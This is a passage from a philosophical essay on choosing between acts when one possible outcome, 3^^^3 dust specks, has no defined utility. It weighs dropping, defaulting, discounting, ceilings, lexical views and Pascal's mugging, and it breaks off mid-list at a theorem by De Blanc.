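The trouble may come from asking for values in too much detail. People put a value on "a good holiday" without first valuing every way it could go. Likewise, the decision-maker might be able to value the broad event that B goes wrong, even though she can't value X itself.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a version of decision theory that starts from such judgments. It attaches both probabilities and values directly to propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow", whereas the usual approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows, treats states, acts and outcomes as sets drawn from a single collection of possibilities. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) defends Jeffrey and Bolker's approach against what he calls "reductive utility", the view that a rational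 agent's utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. If the agent cares about beauty, such a function must also contain some way of identifying beauty from a description of quarks.

Demski thinks this gets things the wrong way round. An agent has beliefs about tables and chairs as well as about quarks, and it can value any of them directly. It needs no complete descriptions of the world, and there may not even be any, since one can always add another detail. The values only have to fit together. If E and F can't both be true, the value of "E or F" must be the average of their values, weighted by probability:

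V(E or F) = [P(E) · V(E) + P(F) · V(F)] / [P(E) + P(F)]

Demski illustrates the advantage with a button. Pushing it on any day is worth 10, and never pushing it is worth −10. A program that searches the history of the world for the push will run forever if there isn't one, so it can't compute the utility of that history. But an agent can still value its situation day by day. Suppose it gives a probability of 1/4 to pushing the button on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never. Its situation is worth 0 at the start. If the first day passes without a push, the probability that it will ever push falls to 1/3 and the value to about −3.3. After a second day without a push, the probability is 1/5 and the value is −6. The agent can see that waiting is making things worse without inspecting an infinite history.

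The approach may also help when a person's concepts don't fit the physical facts, because she can value "my friend is in pain" without translating it into a statement about particles. A reviewer of Demski's post considered this only a hint of a solution, because Demski doesn't say what language the propositions belong to or how their values should change with new observations. X is already described in everyday language, and assigning values to propositions instead of worlds doesn't give X a value. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* assigns utilities to propositions and explicitly allows the utility function to be partial.

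To see what happens with X, let W be the proposition that B leads to either bad or X. Its probability is 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.101. Suppose the decision-maker considers W as a whole and values it at −10, a little worse than the ordinary bad outcome. Then B has an expected utility:

0.899 · 100 + 0.101 · (−10) = 88.89

This is well above 60, so she should choose B, and every term in the sum has a value. But the averaging rule also applies to W:

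−10 = [0.1 · 0 + 0.001 · u(X)] / 0.101

so u(X) = −1,010. By valuing W at −10, she has committed herself to a value for X. If she is willing to defend −1,010, she had a value for X after all. If she isn't, she has no reason to trust −10.

She can test the −10 by changing the probabilities inside W. Suppose the chance of X rises tenfold to 0.01 and the chance of bad falls to 0.091, so that W still has a probability of 0.101. If −10 was right before, W should now be worth −100. If she still values it at about −10, she did not really take X into account, and the broad description has only hidden the gap.

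The same objection seems to apply to her ordinary values, because "good" is a broad description too, and some of the futures it covers may contain outcomes as hard to value as X. But if good, middling and bad all carry the same small chance of such an outcome, that chance cancels whenever she compares acts made up of them. A and B differ in their chance of X, so a broad description can't make the gap harmless in that choice.

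## Leave the gap out of the calculation

When X doesn't cancel and the decision-maker can't tell which side of the break-even value it is on, she still has to choose between A and B. She might try to do this without valuing X. She could refuse to score any act that may lead to X, drop X and rescale the other probabilities, enter a default value such as 0, or ignore X whenever it is unlikely enough. These rules give her five acts the following scores:

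| Rule | A | B | C | D | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the undefined value spread | 60 | none | none | none | none |
| Drop X and rescale | 60 | 89.99 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Give X a default of 0 | 60 | 89.9 | 1 | 50 | 59.94 |
| Ignore outcomes less likely than 0.002 | 60 | 89.99 | none | none | 60 |

The rules give different answers about which act is best. Most of them also implicitly assign X a value, usually one that she would reject if she saw it written down.

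### Let the undefined value spread

On the strict reading of the formula, an act with any chance of X has no expected utility. A is then the only act that has one, but this doesn't show that A is best, because the theory has no rule for comparing an act that has an expected utility with one that doesn't.

She could add a rule that she always prefers an act with a score to one without. Suppose she then had to choose between the bad outcome for certain and an act with a one-in-a-trillion chance of X and otherwise the good outcome. Only the first option has a score, so she would have to take the bad outcome. Whatever finite value X has, this choice is a mistake once the chance of X is small enough, so by following the rule she would be treating X as infinitely bad.

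If she followed the strict reading and stopped at the first undefined term, she would also ignore two things she knows. B is better than A* whatever X is worth, and C is worse than A if X is worse than the bad outcome.

Philosophers have met the same difficulty in studying moral uncertainty, where a person has to decide what to do without being sure which moral theory is correct. One proposal is to treat the theories like states of the world. For each option, she multiplies its "choice-worthiness" under each theory (the strength of the reasons for choosing it) by her confidence in that theory, and adds up the results. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* acknowledges that the total is undefined unless the theories supply quantities and she can compare those quantities across theories. MacAskill (2013), in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism*, argued that this is a serious problem for the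 whole project, because if she has even a little confidence in a theory that makes values incomparable, the expected value of almost every option may be undefined.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a woman who is 99.99 percent confident in utilitarianism. She puts the other 0.01 percent on a theory that allows no comparison between one person's wellbeing and another's, so that an option is better only if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. She can save a hundred lives or prevent a different person's headache. Under utilitarianism these are worth 1,000,000 and 1, but the other theory doesn't rank them.

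One could try out every set of numbers that fits the second theory's ranking, and call an option better only if it wins with all of them. But because the theory ranks so little, almost any numbers fit, including 1 for the lives and a trillion for the headache:

Lives: 0.9999 · 1,000,000 + 0.0001 · 1 ≈ 999,900

Headache: 0.9999 · 1 + 0.0001 · 1,000,000,000,000 ≈ 100,000,001

Some choices of numbers favor the lives and others favor the headache, so she gets no verdict even here. The proposed solution is to rescale each theory's numbers until both sets have the same variance, a measure of how spread out they are. The headache's lead under the second theory can then be no larger than the lives' lead under utilitarianism, so the lives win because she is much more confident in utilitarianism.

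They suggest that the same method could handle incomparable values within a single theory, which is closer to the decision-maker's case. The method doesn't suit X very well, though. Two theories with no common scale need some exchange rate, and a convention may be the best anyone can do. But if the decision-maker thinks X is worse than the bad outcome, she already has a scale, and there is a real question about how much worse X is. If she used a convention that kept X within the usual spread, she would be answering that question without any evidence.

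Infinite values can spread in the same way. If an option has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, its expected choice-worthiness is undefined. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think a reasonable person has to allow for both possibilities with every option, and they admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution.

If X's undefined value makes B's total undefined, she can treat that as a warning and leave the total blank while she looks for a way to cancel X or bound its value. The blank does harm only if she takes it as a reason to reject B or as proof that no comparison is possible.

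### Drop X and rescale

Suppose she deletes X and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. Then

B: (0.899 · 100 + 0.1 · 0) / 0.999 ≈ 89.99

C: (0.01 · 100) / 0.01 = 100

C ranks above A and B and ties with D, even though it has a 99 percent chance of putting dust in 3^^^3 people's eyes.

Some algebra shows what went wrong. Let p be an act's chance of X and S the contribution of its other outcomes. The rescaled score is v = S / (1 − p), which rearranges to

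S + p · v = v

The left side is the ordinary expected utility formula with v in place of u(X). Dropping X is therefore equivalent to valuing it at the act's own average. X is worth 89.99 in B, 100 in C and D, and 60 in A*. No utility function can assign these different values to X, because it must give an outcome the same value in every act. In C and D, the rule makes X as good as the best ordinary outcome.

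Making an act worse can even raise its score under this rule. An even gamble between good and bad scores 50. If she replaces the bad outcome with X, which she considers worse, the gamble becomes D and scores 100.

Rescaling is right when she learns that X won't happen, since that is how people normally update probabilities on new information. But not knowing how bad X is gives her no information about whether it will happen.

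The rule is also harmless when the acts she compares have the same chance of X, as B and A* do, because it divides both contributions by the same number and leaves their order unchanged. When the chances differ but are small, the harm depends on how bad X is. If X is worth −1,000, B's true expected utility is 88.9 instead of the rescaled 89.99, and B still beats A. But she can trust the result only if she knows that X is above −29,900, and if she knows that, she doesn't need to rescale.

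### Ross's argument for ignoring nihilism

*Rejecting Ethical Deflationism*, a 2006 paper by the philosopher Jacob Ross, may seem to offer a better reason for dropping X. Ross argued that a person can ignore moral nihilism when she decides what to do, however likely she thinks it is. According to the kind of nihilism he had in mind, no option is better than another, and no two options are equally good.

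*Rejecting Supererogationism* (Tarsney 2018) quotes an example from Ross in which someone must send a runaway trolley left or right. He is 1 percent confident in a moral theory that favours going left and 99 percent confident in nihilism. His 1 percent confidence gives him some reason to go left. Only a reason to go right could outweigh it, and nihilism gives him none, so he should go left.

This looks a lot like C, where 99 percent of the probability falls on an outcome without a value and the remaining 1 percent favours C. But if nihilism is true, nothing favours either option, whereas when C leads to X, A leads to the middling outcome. The decision-maker would much rather have the middling outcome than X, so she has a strong reason against C, even though she can't put a number on it. Ross's argument would let her ignore a state in which both acts lead to X, but she could already do that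 by cancellation.

Perhaps a person with a more thorough gap could say that she has no view at all about whether X is better or worse than the middling outcome. She might then want to ignore every state in which she can't compare the results. MacAskill's main objection to Ross applies here. He first took Ross to rely on the principle that you should choose x over y if some theory you find possible favours x and none favours y. He then described three theories, each of which ranks two of three options and makes the third incomparable with both. The principle led to a cycle of preferences. Three equally likely states produce the same result for outcomes:

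| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | Good | X | Middling |
| P | Middling | Good | X |
| Q | X | Middling | Good |

Her preference between O and P depends only on state 1, where O is better. Her preference between P and Q depends only on state 2, where P is better, and her preference between Q and O depends only on state 3, where Q is better. She therefore prefers O to P, P to Q and Q to O, so whichever act she picks, she prefers another.

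MacAskill's replacement principle avoids the cycle by requiring every theory that doesn't favour x to treat the options as equally good. Ross can't use it, because nihilism denies that any options are equally good. Tarsney thinks a definition of equality from the philosopher John Broome easily fixes this. Broome counts two things as equal if neither is better than the other, both are better than all the same things, and all the same things are better than both. If nothing is better than anything else, every pair of options meets this definition, so Ross can still set nihilism aside. The incomparable options in MacAskill's example don't meet it, so the cycle doesn't arise.

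The repair seems to work for nihilism, but it doesn't help with C. The middling outcome is better than the bad one, but someone with no view about X can't say that X is better than the bad one. X and the middling outcome are therefore not equal in Broome's sense, so she can't ignore the states in which C leads to one and A leads to the other.

Tarsney worries more about a different objection to Ross. If nihilism is true, no claim about what a person should do is true, including the principle that she should ignore nihilism. Someone 99 percent confident in nihilism can therefore be at most 1 percent confident in the principle. Tarsney tentatively answers that some norms may apply to people whether or not they believe them. The decision-maker doesn't need this answer, since a missing value for dust specks gives her no reason to doubt the rules of rational choice.

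### Give X a default value

Another shortcut is to enter 0 for X. People can do this without noticing, because many spreadsheet formulas treat a blank cell as zero. The scores look sensible, with B first at 89.9, A ahead of D by 60 to 50, and C last.

But the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, so the decision-maker could as well have subtracted 100 from everything. Good would then be 0, middling −40 and bad −100. This is the same utility function written differently, and it should lead to the same choices. If she again enters 0 for X, it doesn't:

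| Act | Score on the original scale | Score after subtracting 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | −40 |
| B | 89.9 | −10 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 0 |
| A* | 59.94 | −39.96 |

D now beats A by 40, and C has gone from last place to joint first. A default of 0 gives X the same utility as the bad outcome on the original scale, but the same utility as the good outcome on the new one.

She can avoid this by tying the default to an outcome instead of a number. If she decides that X is exactly as good as the bad outcome, its value moves from 0 to −100 along with the rest of the scale. D then scores −50, and A beats it by 10 as before. But she has now given X a value that she needs to defend, which is hard because she thinks X is worse than the bad outcome.

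She can still use it as an upper limit, which is how she could reject C, D and A* earlier. But B's 89.9 is then only a maximum, so it doesn't show that B beats A.

A default is harmless if she uses it as a bound on the value of X and her conclusion holds for every value within that bound. Any finite default is also harmless if all the acts have the same chance of X, because it adds the same amount to each act's expected utility. That is why someone who enters 0 for every option under nihilism gets the answer Ross wanted, and would get the same answer by entering a million for every option.

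### Ignore X when it is unlikely

B has only a 0.001 chance of X. Perhaps a sensible person can ignore anything so improbable, however bad it would be. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested something like this as a solution to the St. Petersburg game, which few people would pay much to play. He wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) examines modern versions of the idea and the objections to them.

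Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended ignoring very small probabilities. Smith thinks rationality permits it, and Monton thinks rationality requires it. Smith points out that decision theory already ignores outcomes with a probability of zero, and he argues that people engaged in a practical activity can't be required to be infinitely precise about what counts as zero. Monton argues from the fact that you only live once. An act with a very high expected utility may still be almost certain to make your one life worse, and he thinks expected utility theory gives too little weight to that. Ignoring very small probabilities also lets a person refuse Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward in return for a little money.

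In the simplest version, which Kosonen calls Naive Discounting, you choose a threshold, drop every outcome less likely than that, and rescale the probabilities of the rest. With a threshold of 0.002, X drops out of B, which scores 89.99 and beats A. X stays in C and D, so they have no score, rather than the absurd 100 that rescaling alone gave them. She can still rule them out as before.

Defenders of this rule can accept that X might be far below −29,900 and still hold that an outcome this unlikely shouldn't influence a decision. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on where the threshold is.

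The naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in ten thousand, the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, because reasonable people pay no attention to that risk. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, which he derived from the difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37, a difference he thought would worry nobody. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, close to the chance of fifty tails in a row, and he thinks each person may choose their own within reason. All three thresholds are far below B's 0.001 chance of X, so none of these writers would let the decision-maker ignore X in B. That chance and the threshold of 0.002 are both unrealistically high. In ordinary life, the chance of 3^^^3 specks is presumably low enough for all three writers to ignore.

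Kosonen doubts that any threshold gives the right results. Under Monton's threshold, a chance of one in two quadrillion still counts in full, so however good a certain prize is, a large enough prize at those odds is better. A slightly smaller chance counts for nothing, yet acting on the larger chance seems no more sensible than acting on the smaller one. A vague threshold would make the jump less abrupt.

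### What counts as one outcome

The rule also depends on how finely she divides up the possibilities. B has a 0.1 chance of the bad outcome. If she splits that outcome into a hundred equally likely kinds of bad day, each has a probability of 0.001, which is below the threshold. She then ignores all of them as well as X, and B scores 100. But if she combines the bad outcome with X into the single outcome "B goes wrong", its probability is 0.101, which is too high to ignore.

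A natural answer is to count two outcomes as different only if she prefers one to the other. The hundred bad days then count as one outcome, because she is indifferent between them. Kosonen notes that this doesn't help when a dart may hit any point on a board and every point gives a different prize. Each point may have a probability of zero, but it would be absurd to ignore all of them.

Something similar can happen with X. Suppose D's 0.5 chance of X is a 0.0005 chance of each of a thousand slightly different numbers of specks, all close to 3^^^3. The decision-maker prefers fewer specks to more, so these are a thousand different outcomes, each with a probability below the threshold. She would then ignore all of them and give D a score of 100, even though D has a 0.5 chance of putting dust in an unimaginable number of eyes.

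### Repairs and their costs

Ignoring outcomes can also lead a person to choose an act that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. If a ticket gives a million dollars in some very unlikely state and otherwise nothing, Naive Discounting makes it no better than a worthless piece of paper. Monton would add a rule against such mistakes. Another repair is to bring the unlikely outcomes back as a tiebreaker when two acts otherwise score the same, but Kosonen shows that this is not enough. Her example uses a threshold of 0.03 and treats dollars as units of utility:

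| Lottery | State 1 (0.49) | State 2 (0.01) | State 3 (0.01) | State 4 (0.49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Second | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The second lottery pays more in state 2 and the same in every other state. The $100 prize is below the threshold in both lotteries. Without it, the first lottery scores 0.5 · 10 / 0.99 ≈ 5.05 and the second scores 0.49 · 10 / 0.98 = 5. The worse lottery gets the higher score, and a tie-breaking rule can't correct this because the scores aren't tied.

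Ignoring unlikely states instead of unlikely outcomes fixes this example. States 2 and 3 then disappear from both lotteries, which tie at 5, and the tiebreaker favours the second. But in another of Kosonen's examples, this version produces a cycle. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores any state with a probability below 0.02. One ticket pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2, a second always pays $10, and a third pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise.

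- The first ticket beats the second. Its $1,000 has a probability of exactly 0.02, so it counts, and the ticket is worth $20 on average.
- The second beats the third, because the number 1 alone has a probability of only 0.01. Without it, the choice is between $10 and $1.
- The third beats the first. The tickets pay the same on 1 and different amounts on 2, so these are separate states with a probability of 0.01 each. Without them, the choice is between $1 and nothing.

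Someone could avoid this cycle by dividing up the states once for all three tickets. She would then choose the second ticket from the three, but if the third became unavailable, she would switch to the first. It is hard to see why losing an option she didn't want should change her mind.

A better version, Tail Discounting, ranks an act's outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small amount of probability at each end. It avoids the earlier problems with dominance and with dividing up outcomes. The thousand versions of X in D are all at the bottom of the ranking, with a combined probability of 0.5, so cutting off a small tail removes very few of them. The decision-maker also needs to know only that X is worse than her other outcomes.

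Its main weakness is that it violates the independence axiom, which Kosonen shows leaves it open to a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* defines a money pump as a situation in which an otherwise rational person pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which choices she would face.

This kind of pump could work on the decision-maker as follows. Suppose again that she values fifty years of torture for one person at −20,000. Let G be a gamble with a 1 percent chance of the torture and a 99 percent chance of the good outcome. Its expected utility is −200 + 99 = −101, so she prefers the middling outcome to G. She holds a ticket that gives her the bad outcome with probability 0.9 and otherwise lets her choose between G and the middling outcome.

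1. She predicts that if she gets to choose, she will take the middling outcome. The ticket is therefore worth 0.1 · 60 = 6.
2. Someone offers to commit her to G in advance, for a fee of 1 unit of utility. This would make the overall chance of torture 0.1 · 0.01 = 0.001, which is below her threshold of 0.002.
3. She ignores the torture and scores the commitment at 9.9 / 0.999 − 1 ≈ 8.91. This is more than 6, so she pays.

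She could have had G without giving anything up by choosing it when the time came. The pump also works if she uses Tail Discounting and cuts 0.002 from each end. Maximizing expected utility would have protected her, because the torture would count at every stage and the commitment would have a negative score.

She could avoid paying anyone to commit her by planning to take G if she got the chance, and then sticking to the plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice. But if the chance came, she would have to accept a 1 percent risk of torture when she could have the middling outcome, which she would then think is much better. Kosonen thinks that combining resolute choice with ignoring small probabilities has untenable results.

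Small risks also add up over many choices. If the decision-maker chose an act like B a thousand times, with independent draws, she would have about a 63 percent chance of causing X at least once. Yoaav Isaacs raised a problem about repeated choices, and Smith and Monton replied that a person should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. That seems right, and it would stop her from ignoring X in this series. Kosonen points out that this reply isn't available for the money pump based on independence.

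Risks can also add up over people. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit by the falling bullet is negligible, but it will probably hit somebody. If each person ignores the risk to themselves, firing counts as better for everyone, although it is clearly wrong.

Kosonen concludes that these problems make ignoring small probabilities much less plausible as a theory of rational choice. But she also thinks any treatment of tiny chances of vast value has to give up some principle that seems compelling. Monton notes that even under expected utility theory, two acts can count as equally good when one is better in a state that is possible but has probability zero.

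As a practical shortcut, the rule is safest for a single decision in which the combined probability of all versions of X is far below the threshold and few other people are taking the same risk. Even then, it gives the same answer as expected utility theory only if X is not bad enough to reverse the choice. If harms add without limit, 3^^^3 specks are bad enough at any probability she could realistically assign, so ignoring X would mean rejecting expected utility theory in the case where she most needed it.

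## Extend the utility function to very large numbers

Since leaving X out of the calculation doesn't work, the decision-maker can try to give it a value she is prepared to defend. To do this, she has to extend her utility function to a complete one that gives the same values wherever hers is defined. Such extensions are easy to find, but there are a great many of them, and they assign different values to X.

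### Why the known cases don't settle the answer

The mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that any ranking with some pairs left uncompared has a complete version that keeps every comparison already made, provided that the ranking is transitive and contains no cycles. The idea is to take two unranked outcomes, put either one above the other, and add whatever comparisons transitivity then requires. This can't produce a cycle, because a cycle would mean that the original ranking had already compared the pair. One then repeats the step until no unranked pairs remain. (If there are infinitely many outcomes, the proof needs the axiom of choice.)

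The chosen pair can be ranked in either order, so there is usually more than one complete ordering. If the decision-maker ranks good above middling and middling above bad but says nothing about X, X can go in any of four places. If she adds that X is worse than bad, only one ordering remains. But that ordering doesn't specify how much worse X is than bad, which the formula requires.

In 1962, the economist Robert Aumann dropped the completeness axiom for preferences over lotteries and kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. For lotteries over a finite number of outcomes, he showed that there is still a utility function that gives the higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries a person prefers. The reverse doesn't hold, because the function also ranks pairs about which she has no preference.

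Aumann's theorem therefore guarantees that there is a number she can assign to X, but it doesn't determine which one. If all she has said about X is that it is worse than bad, −1, −900 and −30,000 fit equally well. She should choose B if the number is −1 or −900, and A if it is −30,000. To choose among the extensions, she needs a principle about how harms combine that she accepts for small numbers and is willing to apply to 3^^^3.

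### Add up the harms

The simplest principle is that two separate occurrences of a harm are twice as bad as one. Yudkowsky accepts it in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008). He reasons that the value of saving a life here doesn't depend on how many people live on the far side of the universe, so saving three lives is worth three times as much as saving one. If specks add up in the same way, at −0.0001 each, X is far below the break-even value of −29,900 and she should choose A. X is also far worse than fifty years of torture, which she put at −20,000. In a reply to a reader, Yudkowsky explained that he had picked a number large enough to make the arithmetic unnecessary.

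He also has an argument for people who don't accept adding from the start. It uses a googol (10^100) and a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol).

1. Compare fifty years of torture for one person with torture that is one second shorter for a googol people. The googol people are clearly the worse case.
2. Compare those googol people with a googol times as many, each suffering very slightly less. The larger group is worse again.
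3. Keep making the harm a little milder and the group a googol times larger. A googolplex is a googol multiplied by itself 10^98 times, so there is room for 10^98 small reductions.
4. At the end of the series, compare two specks each for a googolth of a googolplex people with one speck each for a googolplex people. The single specks are worse.
5. Each case is worse than the one before, so a googolplex specks are worse than the torture.

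A tower of five threes is already larger than a googolplex, so the conclusion certainly covers 3^^^3.

*Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) bases this kind of argument on transitivity and Replacement, the premise that things get worse if a suffering becomes a tiny bit less intense and affects 100,000 times as many people. In the post's example, boiling one person in water at 200 degrees is torture, but putting 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees would be worse, and putting 10,000 people in water at 199.98 degrees would be worse still. After 9,000 such steps, 10^18,000 people are in water at 110 degrees.

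Few people want to give up transitivity, since someone with cyclical preferences can end up paying for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. The alternative is to reject Replacement, but this is hard to do for one person's pain, because it means saying that one pain is worse than any number of imperceptibly milder pains. Bentham's Bulldog adds that shortening the pain has the same effect as weakening it. If 100,000 people suffering for nine minutes and 59 seconds are worse than one person suffering for ten minutes, we can repeat the step until we reach a huge number of one-second pains that are worse still. We can then replace each of those with a ten-minute pain of slightly lower intensity and start again.

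Defenders of the argument usually attribute the opposing intuition to scope insensitivity, the effect that the bird survey seemed to show. The warning is fair, but it applies to the argument too. Most of the 10^98 steps compare two unimaginably large crowds, so if the decision-maker can't trust her feelings about such crowds, she also can't trust her feeling that the larger one is worse. The early steps are secure, but she has to decide whether to extend the pattern to the later ones.

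### Set a ceiling

She could instead hold that each additional speck adds a little less than the one before, so that the total approaches a limit. One formula of this kind gives n specks a utility of

u(n specks) = −L · n / (n + 10,000 · L)

where L is the ceiling on how bad any number of specks can be. The factor of 10,000 makes the first speck worth about −0.0001, as before. When n is small compared with 10,000 · L, the total is close to −0.0001 · n, and when n is much larger it is close to −L.

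| Extension | A million specks | A billion specks | 3^^^3 specks | Specks worse than the torture? | A or B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | −100 | −100,000 | −0.0001 · 3^^^3 | Yes | A |
| Ceiling of 10,000 | −99.0 | −9,091 | −10,000 | No | B |
| Ceiling of 25,000 | −99.6 | −20,000 | −25,000 | Yes | B |
| Ceiling of 40,000 | −99.8 | −28,571 | −40,000 | Yes | A |

The four extensions are almost identical up to a million specks, and nobody can judge dust specks precisely enough to tell −99.0 from −100. Yet the extensions give different answers about both the torture and the choice between A and B. With a ceiling, the exact size of 3^^^3 no longer matters, because all sufficiently large crowds have practically the same value. The answer depends instead on L, which she knows no better than she knew u(X).

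This view can also answer the step-by-step argument. Suppose every kind of pain has its own ceiling, which is lower for milder pains, and the ceiling for specks is 10,000. She can then agree that enough slightly milder pains always outweigh a single pain. But when a crowd is so large that its suffering is near the ceiling, replacing it with a larger crowd in milder pain makes things slightly better, because the milder pain has a lower ceiling. She therefore rejects Replacement only for enormous crowds, where it was least secure.

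The drawback is that the badness of a speck depends on how many other people have one. With a ceiling of 10,000 and a billion specks already in existence, one more speck is only 1/121 as bad as the first. It seems wrong that dust in your eye should matter less because strangers in another galaxy have dust in theirs. She also can't tell how much a speck matters without knowing how large the universe is and what happens elsewhere in it. If there are already vastly more than a billion specks, another one hardly matters. She could reply that the formula should cover only the specks her own choice causes, but then two people who each cause a billion specks would together do more harm, by their own reckoning, than one person who causes two billion.

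### Put torture in a class of its own

Many people who choose the specks do so because they think torture is a different kind of harm, to which no quantity of minor irritation could be comparable, and not because they have a ceiling in mind. The usual way to express this is to give each outcome a list of numbers instead of one. If the first entry records torture and the second records specks, then one torture and 100 specks have the value (−1, −100), while no torture and 3^^^3 specks have the value (0, −3^^^3). The outcome with the higher first entry is better, and the second entries matter only if the first are equal. This ordering is called lexical because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then the next. One can still compute expected utility by averaging each entry separately.

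Preferences of this kind satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but violate continuity. The specks are worse than no harm but better than torture, so continuity requires some lottery over those two outcomes to be exactly as good as the specks. No such lottery exists, because any chance of torture makes a lottery worse than the specks, and without that chance the lottery is just no harm, which is better than the specks.

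The main objection to the lexical view starts from a choice between preventing everyone on Earth from stubbing a toe and removing a one in 10^100 chance that one person will be tortured. If torture belongs to a higher class than stubbed toes, you must remove the tiny chance, which seems absurd. Bentham's Bulldog extends the example to 10^100 planets, each facing the same choice. Suppose that preventing the stubbed toes is better on each planet, whatever happens on the others. Then it must be better to prevent them on all the planets. But removing the risk on every planet would have prevented one torture on average, so enough stubbed toes must be worse than a torture.

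Yudkowsky objects that the lower class would never affect what anyone did. Nearly every act slightly changes the probability of torture somewhere, so the first entries are almost never exactly equal. He credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with a similar point about Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, whose First Law forbids them to harm people or let people come to harm. If that law had strict priority, some tiny risk to a person would always determine what a robot did, and the other laws would never affect its behaviour.

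A defender can accept much of this. Real specks carry a small chance of serious harm, so someone who cares only about the higher class still has a reason to prevent them. On this view, most ordinary harms are comparable with torture because of what they might lead to. Specks have no weight against torture only if, as Yudkowsky stipulates, they have no further effects. This is consistent, but the person's decisions then depend entirely on minute differences in the risk of torture, which she cannot estimate. She could treat the smallest risks as zero, but that rule has the problems already described.

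Another defence of the lexical view is that a light touch and a serious injury activate different nerve fibres, so the line between irritation and agony may not be arbitrary. But this biological difference doesn't show that agony matters infinitely more. Water and ice also differ in kind, and we can still compare their weights. If holding a hand in hot water becomes agony after exactly a minute, the lexical view implies that a one in 10^100 chance of one person enduring 60.1 seconds is worse than everyone on Earth enduring 59.9 seconds. A difference in kind could justify a steep rise in badness at that point, but hardly an infinite one.

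Someone who thinks that no number of specks could outweigh the torture doesn't need the lexical view either. If the torture is worth −20,000, a ceiling of 10,000 on the total disvalue of the specks gives the same ranking and still allows trade-offs under risk. She would accept any chance of torture below one half to avoid a certainty of 3^^^3 specks.

An argument that Yudkowsky's readers credit to the economist James Miller is a problem for both positions. Suppose a planet has 3^^^3 inhabitants, and either they all get a speck or a lottery picks one of them for fifty years of torture. People run much larger risks for smaller benefits whenever they drive to a shop, so each inhabitant would presumably choose the lottery. If everyone affected prefers it, it's hard to see how the specks could be the better choice. Kosonen's celebratory gunman example shows that an act can be wrong even though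 everyone regards their own risk as worth taking, but it depends on people rounding their risks down to zero. Here the inhabitants can take the risk fully into account and still prefer it to the speck.

The lexical view doesn't settle the choice between A and B. If the ordinary outcomes good, middling and bad belong to a higher class than specks, X has no weight against them and B is better, by 89.9 to 60. If they belong to the same class as specks and harms within it add up without limit, A is better. The decision-maker would have to say which class her own good and bad days belong to, and she can't learn that from the torture example.

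### Count duplicates once

There may also be too few different experiences to fill 3^^^3 lives. Some people think that if two minds are in exactly the same state throughout, their experience counts only once. Under a physical limit called the Bekenstein bound, an object with the size and energy of a human brain can hold roughly 10^42 bits of information, and so can have at most about 2^(10^42) distinguishable states. That is far smaller than 3^^^3, so nearly all the people in X must be exact duplicates of others at the moment the dust arrives.

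This gives a reason for a ceiling, but the ceiling is much too high to make the specks the lesser evil. Even if there were only a googol different speck experiences, at −0.0001 each they would total −10^96. The torture would still be less bad, and A would still beat B.

The result changes if one counts sensations instead of whole minds. If a dust speck can feel only a million distinguishable ways, X comes to −100 and B is easily the better choice. So she has to decide what makes two experiences the same, which is at least as hard as the question she started with. She also has to apply her answer to torture. If a million people in identical rooms suffer identical agony, counting duplicates once makes this no worse than one person's agony. In a universe large enough for every possible experience to occur somewhere already, nothing anyone does could add a new one. These questions would become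 practical in Dai's futures full of copied minds.

### What happens to expected utility without a ceiling

If harms add without limit, the decision-maker can give X a value, but she may no longer have expected utilities. The best-known warning is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky described in 2007. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people (four carets instead of three) unless you give him five dollars. You don't believe him, but the number is so large that even a very small chance he is telling the truth may outweigh the five dollars.

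The same thing happens with specks. Suppose paying would cost the decision-maker 1 unit of utility, and the stranger threatens 3^^^3 specks. If p is the probability that he will carry out the threat only if she refuses, she should pay when

p · 0.0001 · 3^^^3 > 1

which means whenever p is above 10,000 / 3^^^3. It's hard to be that sceptical. A common rule for assigning probabilities is to halve them for every additional bit needed to describe a hypothesis. If it takes 1,000 bits to describe the stranger's powers and his threat, the rule gives a probability of about 10^−301. That is tiny, but it is enormous compared with 10,000 / 3^^^3. A few more carets would make the threat much worse and hardly any longer to describe.

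The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way out. If somebody has power over N people, at most a small fraction of those involved can have that power, so the probability that she is one of them should be roughly proportional to 1/N. Multiplying N specks by a probability of about 1/N leaves a small expected harm, so she can keep her money. But she would then need an almost unimaginable amount of evidence to believe a true claim of this kind, far more than a stranger would give her by tearing open the sky to demonstrate his powers.

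Pascal's mugging is not just a problem with dishonest strangers. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that an agent can lose all its expected utilities without anyone threatening it. The agent faces an unknown environment that turns inputs into outputs, and it has observed the outputs for a few inputs. The theorem has three conditions:

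- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations. An environment is computable if a program could calculate its outputs.
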